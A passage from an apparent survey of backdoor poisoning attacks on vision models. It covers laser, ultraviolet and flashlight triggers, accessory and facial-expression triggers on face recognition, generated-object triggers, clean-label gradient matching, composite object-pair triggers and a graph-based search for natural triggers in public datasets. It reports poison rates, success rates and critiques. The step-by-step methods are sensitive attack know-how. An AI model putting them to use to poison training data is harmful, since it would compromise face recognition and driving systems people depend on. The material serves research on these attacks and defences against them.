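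An automated search chooses the shift. It briefly trains a trial network to measure how easily the network learns each candidate, and penalises shifts that change the images too much. At a poison rate of 5%, the resulting triggers had an ASR of 96.3% to 99.7% on four datasets, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. Shifts chosen at random also worked, with an ASR of 83.5% to 92.0%.

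### Real light, shadows and rain

The attacks on image classifiers described so far added their effects in software. *LaserGuider* (2024) argues for physical triggers because an attacker usually cannot edit what a car's camera records. Its trigger is laser light, which an attacker can switch on briefly from a distance. Stickers and sunglasses offer less control, since someone has to attach or wear them. The paper also criticises an earlier LED lamp attack because the attacker had to place the lamp very close to both the object and the camera.

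In *FIGhost* (2025), the attacker marks a traffic sign with fluorescent ink and later shines invisible ultraviolet light on it to make the ink glow. Because the glow varies with distance and surrounding light, the attacker simulates many such conditions when making the training images. In a physical demonstration, an object detector and a vision-language model both identified the sign correctly without the ultraviolet light and misidentified it with the light on. The method could also make the system miss a sign or detect one on a blank board.

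*Flashy Backdoor* (2024) uses simulated light to plant a backdoor in a gesture classifier, then tests it with real light. The classifier receives its input from an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. The researchers inserted artificial flashes into the training recordings, leaving an unaltered frame between flashes to give the camera's pixels time to reset. They then made new recordings while flashing a household flashlight or a red laser pointer into the camera. They suggest using a more powerful flashlight or a narrower beam to address the remaining difficulties.

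Shadows and raindrops are more familiar from research on adversarial examples. For *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022), researchers used cardboard to cast a shadow on a US speed-limit sign in sunlight. They filmed 220 frames while moving towards the sign, as a car would, and counted how many the classifier got wrong. They did the same indoors with a flashlight, and report that the attack worked consistently in both settings. The shadows were real, but the classifier had no backdoor, so the attacker had to find a shadow shape that exploited its existing weaknesses.

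The position of raindrops also matters. In *AdvRain* (2023), simulated raindrops lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by 3% when placed randomly and by 60% when the attack chose their positions. However, *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that naturally occurring raindrops can also mislead unpoisoned networks. An experiment with a rain-triggered backdoor would therefore need an unpoisoned model for comparison. Otherwise, it could count errors caused by the rain alone as backdoor successes.

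Weather can also interfere with other kinds of trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that backdoors trained on a trigger with a fixed appearance and position become much less effective when either one changes. *BadDreamer* (2026), which attacks models that predict driving video, tries to avoid this problem. Its trigger is a delivery rider dressed in yellow, whom the attacker edits into video clips. The attacker darkens the rider in night scenes and adds reflected light in rainy ones, so that the model learns to respond to the rider in any weather.

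### Looking natural and occurring naturally

In this literature, a "natural" trigger is often one that only looks natural. Jiang and colleagues use the term for reflections, photo filters, weather effects and even slight warping of the image. To decide whether a colour shift is natural enough, they measure how similar the altered image is to the original. An effect can therefore count as natural even if it never occurs unless an attacker adds it. In Refool, the attacker adds a reflection to the training images and then adds another to each image that should activate the backdoor. The reflection may look accidental, but the attacker still has to modify images at inference time, as with a stamped patch.

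Cheng and colleagues come closer to joining the two ideas. They call a trigger stealthy if the altered image, with its original label, could have come from the same distribution as the ordinary data. So a perfectly stealthy trigger would lie inside X, in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's notation, and an untouched photograph could contain it. Cheng and colleagues' sunset images probably fall short of this standard, since unpoisoned networks misclassified so many of them. CIFAR-10 may contain few photographs like these, although sunset photographs are common.

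A trigger made with real light can still be unnatural. A camera can record a flashing laser pointer or a sign glowing under ultraviolet light, but a car is unlikely to encounter either unless somebody arranges it. Rain and sunsets occur on their own, but they may be too common for the backdoor to stay hidden.

Textures and colours can occur naturally as features of objects, like the striped walls and green paint in the 2018 attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. A tint over the whole image also occurs in real photographs, for example under coloured lamps, but Jiang and colleagues' main experiments added the tint in software.

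### Do unplanned reflections or weather activate these backdoors?

The main experiments on Refool, the sunset trigger and the colour shift don't show whether naturally occurring versions of these features activate the backdoors. Liu, Ma and colleagues measured Refool's attack success rate only with reflections added in software, taken from the same set that the attacker used for poisoning. They examined real reflections only on unpoisoned networks. Cheng and colleagues made their sunset test images with their own converter and did not report how the backdoored models classified real sunset photographs.

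A network poisoned with Refool might learn to respond to reflections in general. Reflections in shop windows and windscreens would then activate the backdoor without the attacker's help. Or it might learn only features that the selected reflections share, in which case the trigger would behave more like a hidden stamp, and an ordinary reflection would rarely work. Both possibilities are compatible with a high ASR on the attacker's own reflections. The small change in clean accuracy doesn't distinguish between them, because the test sets may contain few reflections.

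The evidence on whether real reflections would work as triggers is indirect and mixed. Refool trains on many different reflections, which should help the network generalise beyond any one of them, and Liu, Wang and colleagues report that their driving backdoor transfers between reflected objects, though again with reflections added in software. But Jiang and colleagues found that saving the triggered images as JPEG files at 75% quality cut Refool's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 92.5% to 44.6%, which suggests that the network relied partly on fine detail that a real camera might not reproduce. A real reflection would also differ from the attacker's in brightness, position and content, and Li and colleagues found that these kinds of differences weakened fixed triggers.

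The purple filter is better evidence that something other than the intended trigger can activate a backdoor. Before detoxification, Cheng and colleagues' classifier would probably have misclassified some ordinary photographs with a similar purple tint. The researchers introduced detoxification to hide the backdoor from scanners, but it trains the model to classify such images correctly, so it should also make these errors less common. It may also have made the model depend on traces of the converter that real sunsets lack. Testing the finished model on real sunset photographs would show whether this happened.

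Jiang and colleagues tested random colour shifts, applied to images before classification, as a possible defence against the colour trigger. Shifts in the opposite direction to the trigger cancelled it, but others had little effect or even raised the ASR. The backdoor therefore tolerates some variation in colour. All the images used to calculate the ASR already contained the trigger, so this test doesn't measure how often a camera's own colour cast would activate the backdoor on an untouched photograph.

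## Do ordinary objects, accessories and facial attributes work as triggers?

Most of the experiments with reflections, sunsets and colour shifts tested the effect only in edited images. Accessories such as sunglasses are easier to test in reality, because researchers can photograph people wearing them.

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) tested physical objects as backdoor triggers for face recognition. They knew of no public dataset in which the same object appeared on many people, so they made one. Ten volunteers posed with and without seven items: sunglasses, a bandana, clip-on earrings, coloured dot stickers, white tape and two temporary face tattoos. The researchers took 535 phone photos without the items and 2,670 with them, both indoors and outdoors.

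### Seven accessories on ten faces

Wenger and colleagues used the same dirty-label method as Gu and colleagues' stop-sign attack. They chose a target person and an item, then labelled photographs of volunteers wearing the item as the target and added them to the training set. In the main tests, these roughly 140 photographs made up a quarter of the training set. They started with networks that could already recognise other people's faces, replaced the last layer, and trained only the last two layers on this training set. They repeated each attack with every volunteer as the target and averaged the results for three standard network designs.

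| Item | ASR, VGG16 | ASR, ResNet50 | ASR, DenseNet | Clean accuracy, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99–100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% | 94–100% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90–98% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 90–99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 90–99% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% | 94–98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% | 63–92% |

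Even networks without a backdoor had an ASR of about 10%, apparently because the tests included the target's own photographs. Every item except the earrings had a far higher ASR without ruining the classifier. The paper's description of the effect on clean accuracy as negligible is true of sunglasses, but the stickers and tattoos lowered clean accuracy by seven to ten percentage points in two of the networks.

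In a smaller test, the researchers put a yellow smiley sticker on everyday objects such as mugs, laptops and running shoes. Both the attack success rate and clean accuracy settled at around 90% once mislabelled pictures made up more than 5% of the training set.

### Why earrings did worse

Earrings remained a poor trigger even with more mislabelled photographs in the training set. When these photographs made up 40% of the set, VGG16's ASR rose to 80%, but its clean accuracy fell to 75%.

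Size probably doesn't explain why the earrings worked less well, since the tattoos were about as small and worked well. To test the effect of position, Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face and the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck, then trained new models. On VGG16, the ASR rose from 69% to 99% for earrings, but fell from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. The farther they placed an earring from the centre of the face, the lower the ASR. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the model's answer highlighted the face, even when the person was wearing earrings.

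DenseNet's ASR was 100% with sunglasses at the neck and 95% with the bandana there, which seems to contradict this account, but its clean accuracy fell to 82% and 64% respectively. The researchers found that models trained with triggers away from the face often identified people wearing no trigger as the target. They think these models had learned to associate facial features in the mislabelled photographs with the target. Such a model would make the same mistake when those people wore earrings, so part of the ASR measured for earrings is probably not due to the earrings, and they may be an even weaker trigger than the table suggests.

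The explanation may apply only to networks already trained to recognise faces. Most of the layers were fixed and may have passed on little information about ears and necks. A network trained from scratch might learn to use earrings more easily, which these experiments don't rule out.

### Smiles and ageing filters

In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) looked for triggers in the face itself, because airport staff can ask a traveller to remove sunglasses. They used photographs of ten celebrities from a public dataset annotated for smiles, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and slightly open mouths. For each expression, they took some of the pictures that showed it and labelled them as the target person.

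At a poison rate of 50%, the ASR was 90% for smiles, 80% for open mouths, 70% for arched eyebrows and 60% for narrowed eyes. At a rate of 33%, the ASR ranged from 30% to 70%. Each figure comes from ten test photographs, so one photograph changes it by ten points. The results show that a network can learn an expression as a trigger, but the samples are too small to rank the four expressions reliably.

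A smile is also too common to meet Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's requirement that few ordinary inputs contain the trigger. Sarkar and colleagues avoid this problem by using expressionless faces as the clean training images, so no smiling face in the training data has a correct label. An ordinary photo collection would contain many correctly labelled smiling faces, which would weaken the backdoor or expose it.

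In a second experiment, Sarkar and colleagues used FaceApp, a photo-editing app, to edit pictures of one celebrity, and labelled them as another. At a poison rate of 15%, the ASR was 94.7% for a filter that makes people look younger, 89.5% for an artificial smile, 85% for ageing and 68.4% for makeup. Clean accuracy stayed above 90%. The ASR figures are consistent with test sets of only 19 or 20 pictures. The makeup and younger-look filters each changed about 79% of the image but had very different success rates, so the amount of change is a poor guide to how well a filter works as a trigger.

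### Adding the object with an image generator

Wenger and colleagues had already found a way to avoid the work of photographing volunteers. They photographed the sunglasses and bandana without a wearer, cut them out digitally and pasted them onto ordinary portraits for training. People wearing the real items then activated the backdoor about as often as edited pictures did.

Pasted objects often look out of place, however. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, replaced the pasting with generative image editing. Their VSSC trigger, named after the four properties in the title, is a recognisable object that looks different in each picture and suits the scene. Their main example is a red flower added to pictures of dogs. The procedure is mostly automatic:

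1. The attacker gives a large language model the names of the classes and asks for common objects that would look natural with them.
2. An image editor adds each suggested object to a sample of pictures. The attacker keeps objects for which enough of the edits succeed, with a threshold of one half in the classification experiments.
3. The editor adds the chosen object to the pictures the attacker wants to poison, adjusting its size, position and appearance to each scene.
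4. A vision-language model checks whether the object is present and fits the background. If it doesn't, the editor tries again, and after a set number of failures the attacker discards the picture.
5. The attacker labels the accepted pictures as the target class, for example "Maltese dog".

Some objects fail the second step. The researchers tried to poison 10% of the dog pictures with a food bag, but only enough edits passed to poison 0.91%. A varied dataset also limits the choice of object, because few objects look natural with both animals and vehicles. The attacker can either accept some odd pictures or leave certain classes out of the attack.

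The table gives the ASR for ResNet-18. The training sets contained 15 breeds of dog or 11 kinds of food, and the poison rate was 5% except in the last column. For the third column, the researchers printed edited pictures and photographed the prints.

| Trigger | Edited pictures | Printed and rephotographed | Real objects | Real objects, 30% poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower, dogs | 95.7% | 97.6% | 65% | 89% |
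| Harness, dogs | 89.7% | – | 61% | 83% |
| Nuts, food | 93.9% | 93.3% | 60% | 81% |
| Strawberry, food | 91.2% | – | 62% | 83% |

The edited objects withstood distortion well. A BadNets-style black-and-white patch had an attack success rate of 99.6% on edited dog pictures but 0% after printing, although the printing test used only three pictures per class. The red flower also withstood blurring, compression and noise best overall. Compression and noise disabled almost all the invisible triggers in the comparison.

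The researchers tested real objects with 100 new photographs per trigger. At the same poison rate, the ASR was about 30 points lower than on edited pictures. The network may have learned partly to recognise the flowers drawn by the editor, which are still present in a printed picture. In a comparison of editing methods, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that better editors raised the ASR with real objects, which supports this explanation. It may not account for the whole gap, because the new photographs also differed in other ways.

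Wenger and colleagues probably saw no such gap because they trained on cut-out photographs of the same items that people later wore. Herath and colleagues' attack, which used generated sunglasses, might succeed less often with real ones.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested whether people notice the editing by showing 40 participants ten pictures of dogs with added harnesses and ten of dogs with real ones. The participants knew how the attack worked but misjudged 51.3% of the pictures, about as many as they would by guessing.

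### Why correct labels make the attack harder

These attacks all use false labels, and a shared object such as a pair of sunglasses makes the false labels easier to spot. Clean-label poisoning avoids that risk but makes the network less likely to learn the trigger. If a photograph labelled "Tom" shows Tom, the network can classify it correctly from his face without using the sunglasses.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, tested how strongly networks rely on such genuine features. They added noise to every training image to disrupt these features, changing pixel values by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. One network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 86.0% to 76.7%. They also found that triggers that vary from image to image are harder to learn than fixed ones. When the attacker poisoned 1% of the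 data, the varying triggers' ASR was more than 30 points lower. When the attacker could alter only images of the target class, two existing attacks with faint, varying triggers had an ASR of at most 2.2% on a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

Zhu and colleagues chose a conspicuous attribute that a person might really have as the trigger, because a faint trigger is too weak to outweigh facial features and a stronger artificial pattern would look suspicious. They used portraits of 20 people and edited 320 of the target's 400 training pictures to add a purple hi-top (a tall hairstyle with short sides), leaving the labels correct. When they edited the same hairstyle onto other people, two networks identified them as the target 78.2% and 80.6% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. Three other combinations of hairstyle and colour had an ASR of 74% to 87%. For ordinary photographs,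 they used an oil-painting style as the trigger, with ASRs of 66.4% and 59.3%.

Keeping the labels correct requires the attacker to alter a very large number of pictures. Zhu and colleagues altered 80% of the target class in their main tests and needed about 60% for an attack success rate above 50%. They also assume that nobody checking the data knows what the target looks like. A colleague of the target would probably be suspicious of 320 portraits showing that person with tall purple hair.

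### Sunglasses that never appear in the training data

In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) found a way to use far fewer altered pictures and hide the trigger completely. They collected 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers, with seven accessories as possible triggers. In their scenario, the backdoor only has to work for one employee, who puts on a particular pair of sunglasses so that a face recognition system identifies the wearer as the chief executive.

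The researchers first tried adding correctly labelled photographs of the target person in sunglasses. Even when these made up 10% of the target's pictures, the attack success rate was 0% for four of the five pairs of people they tested.

Their most effective method, gradient matching, uses photographs of the target without sunglasses. During training, a network calculates a gradient, which determines how it changes its weights to reduce its errors. The attacker calculates the gradient that would teach the network to identify the employee in sunglasses as the chief executive. Call this gₐ. The attacker then makes small changes to the chief executive's photographs until training on them produces a similar gradient, gₚ. To do this, the attacker minimises

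1 − (gₚ · gₐ) / (‖gₚ‖ ‖gₐ‖),

which is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. Training on the altered photographs then pushes the weights towards the false identification, although every label is correct and nobody in those pictures is wearing the sunglasses.

With pixel changes of up to 16 on the 255-point scale, altering 5% of the target's pictures gave an ASR of 85% to 99.4% for the five pairs. Altering 10% raised this to 97.8% to 100%. Clean accuracy stayed above 99%. But when the researchers halved the permitted change to make the alterations harder to see, altering 10% of the pictures gave an ASR of 98% for one pair, about 50% for two, 22% for another and 0% for the last. The attacker needs photographs of the employee in the sunglasses and access to some of the target's training images. In these tests, the attacker also knew the network's design.

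### What makes an object a good trigger?

Sunglasses are the most consistently successful trigger in these experiments. Dao and colleagues suggest this is because sunglasses cover the eyes and nose, which a network would otherwise use to identify the person. The same attack worked much less well on pictures of cats with a tennis ball, which leaves the cat visible. With the larger pixel changes and 10% of the target class altered, the ASR was 10% to 36% for five target species. The animal classifier also used a different network and dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of covering important features.

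Size seems to matter less than what the object covers. In one test, Wenger and colleagues added photos of their ten volunteers to a dataset of 65 public figures and poisoned only those photos. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still had an ASR of at least 97%, even though the tattoos are small. ASR dropped to 85% for the dot stickers and 68% for the white tape. Large objects have an advantage in poor-quality images, where sunglasses and the bandana often kept working after blur or noise had reduced the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

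Face recognition experiments may also make a trigger's position seem more important than it is, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues' striped wall worked as a trigger in the background. A trigger only has to be in a part of the image that the classifier uses.

How much the object's appearance should vary depends on how the attacker intends to use it. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared two ways of adding green glasses to a face verification system's training images, with 1% of the images poisoned. One method blended the same glasses into every face, and the other generated a different version for each. Both had an ASR of about 91% on edited pictures. In a test with 50 photographs of people wearing real green glasses, the ASR fell to 63% for the first method and 81% for the second. Zhu and colleagues found that a fixed appearance is easier to learn, and it may be enough for someone who always wears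 the same pair. An attacker who wants any similar object to work should include more variety in the training images.

As with green cars, the object should be rare among correctly labelled examples of other classes, which is why Zhu and colleagues recommend an unusual attribute value. Images in the target class that resemble the trigger can help the attacker. For one pair in Dao and colleagues' study, the network mistook the person in sunglasses for the target 26% of the time before the researchers added any photographs with the trigger. They suspect that the target's ordinary eyeglasses resembled the sunglasses. When they removed training pictures with strong trigger-like features, the ASR fell sharply.

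## Can a combination of familiar objects be the trigger?

An attacker who uses a single object as a trigger needs one that rarely appears in correctly labelled images. A suitable combination is easier to find, because two common objects may seldom appear together. If 10% of photographs show a dog and 10% show an umbrella, and the two appear independently, only 1% show both. The classifier can still recognise dogs and umbrellas correctly but make the error the attacker intended when an image shows both.

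Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, built backdoors triggered by combinations of familiar objects. In their main example, a face recognition model correctly identifies Aaron Eckhart and Lopez Obrador in separate pictures, but when both men appear in the same picture, it identifies them as a third person, Casy Preslar. The attacker doesn't need particular photographs of the two men, because the model responds to their faces in general.

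Before choosing a label, a classifier gives every class a score. Lin and colleagues observed that a picture with features of two classes gets a high score for both, even if the model has only ever trained on one class at a time. Because the attack relies on features the model already recognizes, the attacker only has to teach it a new answer for when two of them appear together.

### The training mix

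Lin and colleagues assume the attacker has the full training set and trains the model, for example as a contractor. The attacker first needs pictures that combine two classes. In CIFAR-10 and the German traffic-sign dataset, a single object fills most of each small image, so the researchers cut two images in half and joined the halves. For faces, they cropped the face from one photograph and pasted it into the background of another, varying its size and position.

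In the CIFAR-10 attack, an aeroplane and a car together should produce the label "bird". The training set has three parts:

| Part | Example | Label | Images | What it teaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | A ship | Ship | 25,000 | To recognise each class as usual |
| Combinations within one class | Half of one ship joined to half of another | Ship | 25,000 | To ignore the join |
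| Trigger combinations | Half an aeroplane joined to half a car | Bird | 5,000 | To answer "bird" when both are present |

The training data includes combinations within one class because joining two images leaves a sharp line between them. If only the "bird" combinations had this line, the model could learn to predict "bird" from the line and ignore the aeroplane and the car. This happened when Lin and colleagues left out the same-class combinations. The ASR rose from 80.8% to 98.4%, but a backdoor scanner recovered a straight line as the trigger. The model had learned something close to a stamped pattern, so the higher ASR was a sign that the composite attack had failed.

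The ordinary images matter too. Without them, clean accuracy was 78.7% instead of 82.4%, and the scanner again detected the joins.

The attacker makes new combinations for each pass through the training data, so the model doesn't memorise particular pictures. An extra term in the training objective compares the network's internal representations of aeroplanes, cars and birds. It pulls representations of images with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. Lin and colleagues found that this made training more stable.

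They report that the face attack needs very few poisoned images, with 467 trigger combinations in a training set of about 600,000, or 0.08%. That figure understates how much the attacker changes. The 467 combinations are different in each pass, and combinations within one class make up about half of the training set. Someone who could only add 467 mislabelled pictures to a company's dataset would be carrying out a different attack.

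The attacker can also start from a finished model and retrain part of it. On CIFAR-10, retraining only the last layer gave an ASR of 22.5%, compared with 62.8% for the last three layers and 77.0% for the last five.

### How well the combinations work

Lin and colleagues tested four classification tasks, including one that sorts news text by topic. They measured the attack success rate on the combination alone and, where there was room, on the combination added to an example from another class. For faces, they added it by putting the two trigger people in the background of someone else's portrait.

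| Task | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, backdoor | ASR, combination alone | ASR, added to another example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% | – |
| Traffic signs | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% | – |
| Faces | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| News topics | 89.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 84.1% |

The backdoor hardly affects clean accuracy, partly because the ordinary test images contain few or no trigger combinations. Larger combinations also work. The ASR was 85.0% when the face trigger required three people instead of two, and 83.6% when it required four.

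Most of these test images were cut and pasted in the same way as the training images. A real photograph would not show half an aeroplane joined to half a car, so the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence of whether the backdoor would work on a photograph of a car parked beside an aeroplane. The researchers also made 18 face pictures by hand in Photoshop that looked more natural. The backdoor worked on eight of the nine that showed only the trigger people and seven of the nine that included someone else.

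It is also unclear how precisely the model learns the pair. The training set contains no correctly labelled combinations of two different classes, so no example directly shows the model that an aeroplane and a truck are not a bird. When Lin and colleagues joined random pairs from all ten classes, "bird" was an unusually common answer for pairs that included an aeroplane or a car. This suggests that the model had not simply learned to label every mixture "bird". However, they don't report separate results for similar pairs, such as an aeroplane and a truck.

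### A person under an umbrella

The best evidence for natural combinations comes from object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object in a photograph and labels it. Photographs for this task usually show several objects, so the attacker can use combinations that already appear in them instead of creating new ones.

In one attack, Lin and colleagues trained a detector to report a traffic light whenever a person held an umbrella overhead. They used the boxes in COCO, a large public dataset of everyday scenes, to define the trigger:

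- The centre of the umbrella is above the top of the person's box.
- The centre of the person is between the umbrella's left and right edges.
- The two boxes overlap by more than 7% of the total area they cover.
- The person's box has between 0.6 and 2.4 times the area of the umbrella's, so that both are probably at a similar distance from the camera.

The attacks on COCO also used two other combinations, and the poisoned photographs made up about 0.7% of the training set on average. The attacker changed only their annotations. The detector scored 0.769 for finding the false traffic light in unedited test photographs, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.566 on ordinary objects, compared with 0.568 for a detector without the backdoor. In one example, the backdoored detector behaved normally when people and an umbrella were in the picture but nobody was holding the umbrella overhead. The researchers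 also activated the backdoor with a few photographs they took themselves.

Lin and colleagues tried six other combinations, with scores from 0.521 for a keyboard and mouse detected as a toaster to 0.75 for a person walking a dog detected as a stop sign. These scores measure how accurately the detector finds and places the false object, so they are not attack success rates (ASRs) in the usual sense. The overall ASR of 76.5% nevertheless averages them with the classification results. The four classification tasks alone average 85.5%.

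Two backdoor scanners missed the composite attack in 2020. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) reran the CIFAR-10 version with the original code and correctly identified "bird" as the target class, so the attack can be detected. More recent work combines an artificial trigger with a natural condition. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) attacks models that label every pixel of an image, and its backdoor can require both a particular pattern on an object and a particular object colour.

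### Searching existing datasets for triggers

Lin and colleagues chose their object pairs by looking at which ones often appeared together. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues turned this kind of search into a general method in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (2022). They wanted to make physical triggers easier to study, because the photographs for the 2020 accessory experiments had taken months to collect.

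Wenger and colleagues' triggers differ slightly from Lin and colleagues' pairs, because a single object, such as a pair of jeans, is the trigger for many classes. The attacker gives the same false label to photographs of guitars, motorcycles and scarves that also show jeans. Photographs of these objects without jeans keep their correct labels. Wenger and colleagues call the resulting collection a natural backdoor dataset. The attacker alters no images, so this is clean-image poisoning.

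A good trigger appears with many other classes, and often enough with each to provide training examples. To find one, the researchers represent the dataset as a graph, a set of points called nodes joined by lines called edges. The method has four steps:

1. Make a node for each kind of object. Join two nodes if at least 15 photographs show both objects, and give the edge a weight equal to the number of those photographs.
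2. Rank the nodes by centrality, a measure of how well connected each one is, and choose a high-ranking object as the trigger.
3. From the objects joined to the trigger, choose as many as possible that are not joined to one another. Such a group is called an independent set, and its members become the classes to poison.
4. Collect photographs of each class with and without the trigger, and change the labels on those that contain it.

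### A small example

Suppose a dataset has six kinds of object, with these invented counts of photographs that show two of them:

| Pair | Photographs | Pair | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeans, motorcycle | 120 | Jeans, scarf | 70 |
| Jeans, guitar | 110 | Motorcycle, helmet | 200 |
| Jeans, skateboard | 90 | Skateboard, helmet | 65 |
| Jeans, helmet | 75 | Guitar, scarf | 4 |

The guitar and scarf pair falls below the threshold of 15, so the graph has seven edges. Degree, the simplest measure of centrality, counts the edges at each node. Jeans have five, helmets three, motorcycles and skateboards two each, and guitars and scarves one each. A weighted version adds up the photographs for those edges instead, giving 465 for jeans, 340 for helmets and 320 for motorcycles.

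Wenger and colleagues mostly use betweenness, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others. For node i it is

cᵢ = Σ σⱼₖ(i) / σⱼₖ,

where σⱼₖ is the number of shortest routes between nodes j and k, and σⱼₖ(i) is the number of those that pass through i. The sum covers every pair of other nodes.

The five objects other than jeans form ten pairs. Two of these, motorcycle–helmet and skateboard–helmet, have a direct edge, so they add nothing to the score for jeans. Motorcycles and skateboards have two equally short routes between them, through jeans and through helmets, so this pair adds ½. For the other seven pairs, the only shortest route is through jeans, so each adds 1. Jeans therefore score 7.5, helmets 0.5 and everything else 0, so jeans become the trigger.

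All five remaining objects are joined to jeans, but helmets are also joined to motorcycles and skateboards. The largest independent set therefore leaves out helmets and keeps motorcycles, skateboards, guitars and scarves. Finding the largest set is impractical in big graphs, so the researchers repeatedly run a faster algorithm that finds an independent set to which nothing more can be added. A run that starts with helmets must exclude motorcycles and skateboards, so it stops at three classes. Running the algorithm several times makes it more likely to find the set of four.

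The attacker might then choose "scarf" as the target class and give this label to photographs of motorcycles, skateboards and guitars that include jeans. If helmets had stayed in the set, many photographs labelled "helmet" would also show a motorcycle, making both classes harder to learn. Many of the mislabelled helmet photographs would also show motorcycles, so the model might associate motorcycles, rather than jeans, with the target class.

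If the threshold were 70, the graph would no longer join skateboards to helmets, and the method could put them in the same set even though 65 photographs show both. When Wenger and colleagues raised the threshold from 20 to 60 in ImageNet, clean accuracy steadily fell, which they attribute to overlaps of this kind.

### Jeans, fences and wheels

Wenger and colleagues searched ImageNet and Open Images, a collection of about 1.7 million photographs with labels for many of the objects in each. ImageNet normally has only one label per photograph, so they used additional labels that another model produced. They chose the confidence threshold for these labels by checking 20 photographs by hand. At that threshold, the labels for those photographs included 14 objects that weren't there and missed 16 that were, so the ImageNet graph is probably rather noisy.

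They kept triggers that had at least five classes to poison, each with at least 200 ordinary photographs and 50 containing the trigger. They also excluded human features such as eyes and hands, which would often activate a backdoor by accident. Ranking by betweenness left 15 candidates in ImageNet and four in Open Images.

In Open Images, jeans appeared with objects including guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas, high heels and horses, and wheels appeared with trains, aeroplanes, ambulances and wheelchairs. In ImageNet, chain-link fences appeared with tigers, cougars, Arctic foxes, baseball players and pickup trucks.

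Wheels are an odd trigger because most of these objects have them. In this dataset, a photograph of an ambulance counts as trigger-free only if the wheels are out of view or unlabeled. An attacker can't add a wheel to an ambulance the way they could put a potted plant beside a coffee cup.

Wenger and colleagues also looked for classes that two triggers could poison together. Chain-link fences and website screenshots shared the most, with 111 classes, mainly animals. The dataset may still not have enough photographs with both triggers. For example, it could have many pictures of tigers behind fences and many of tigers on websites, but none with both. They did not train a model on such combinations.

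### Accuracy on natural backdoor datasets

For the main tests, the researchers used three triggers from each dataset, usually with ten classes and at least 250 ordinary photographs per class. Photographs with false labels made up 20% of the training data. The researchers retrained the last three layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet. They report trigger accuracy, which is essentially the ASR.

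| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Open Images, no backdoor | 79% | 0% |
| Open Images, centrality only | 58% | 63% |
| Open Images, centrality and independent set | 72% | 68% |
| ImageNet, no backdoor | 81% | 0% |
| ImageNet, centrality only | 59% | 71% |
| ImageNet, centrality and independent set | 70% | 58% |

On Open Images, choosing an independent set improved both clean accuracy and trigger accuracy. On ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy by 11 percentage points but lowered trigger accuracy by 13. Wenger and colleagues justify this step mainly with the Open Images results. The ImageNet results support using it to keep classes distinct, but not to strengthen the trigger. When classes overlap, photographs with the trigger may contain other objects that the model has also learned to associate with the target, which could explain why trigger accuracy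 was higher without the independent set.

Even with the full method, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by seven points on Open Images and 11 on ImageNet. This loss is much larger than in Lin and colleagues' tests, although the paper describes it as small. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice it.

The trigger is also weaker than one that researchers photograph for the purpose. At the same poison rate, the yellow smiley sticker from the 2020 experiments had a trigger accuracy of 84% and a clean accuracy of 89%. The sticker always looked the same, whereas jeans vary in colour and position and may be only partly visible. For attacks on models that label every pixel, *ConSeg* (2025) similarly attributes the low ASR of natural triggers to their weaker signal. Trigger accuracy for jeans on Open Images also varied with the network design, from 61% to 75%.

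### From ten classes to a thousand

These experiments show that large public datasets contain enough material to train a backdoor without editing or taking any photographs. They are much weaker evidence that an attacker could poison one of those datasets as a whole. In a training set with 250 ordinary photographs in each of ten classes, adding 625 mislabelled ones gives a poison rate of 20%. The same 625 would be only 0.05% of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, and the other photographs of jeans and fences would keep their correct labels and counteract the false ones.

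Wenger and colleagues made the task larger by adding classes that they didn't poison. With the jeans trigger on Open Images, trigger accuracy was 68% with five extra classes and 63% with ten. On ImageNet, it was 64% and 58%. But the largest task still had only 20 classes, and they removed photographs from the extra classes if they also showed objects from the poisoned ones. An attacker who can change only a few labels in someone else's dataset can't remove those photographs.

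Common triggers also cause errors that the reported clean accuracy leaves out, because the researchers measured it only on photographs without the trigger. If one in five ordinary photographs showed jeans, and the Open Images averages applied, the model would misclassify at least 68% of those with jeans. Its accuracy on all photographs would be at most about 64%, compared with 79% for a model without the backdoor.

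## Can a backdoor be planted by changing labels alone?

Wenger and colleagues chose which photographs went into the training set for their attack, which used jeans, fences and wheels as triggers, but they didn't edit any of them. A dishonest labelling contractor has less control. They can see the images and falsify the labels, but they can't edit, add or remove images, or influence training.

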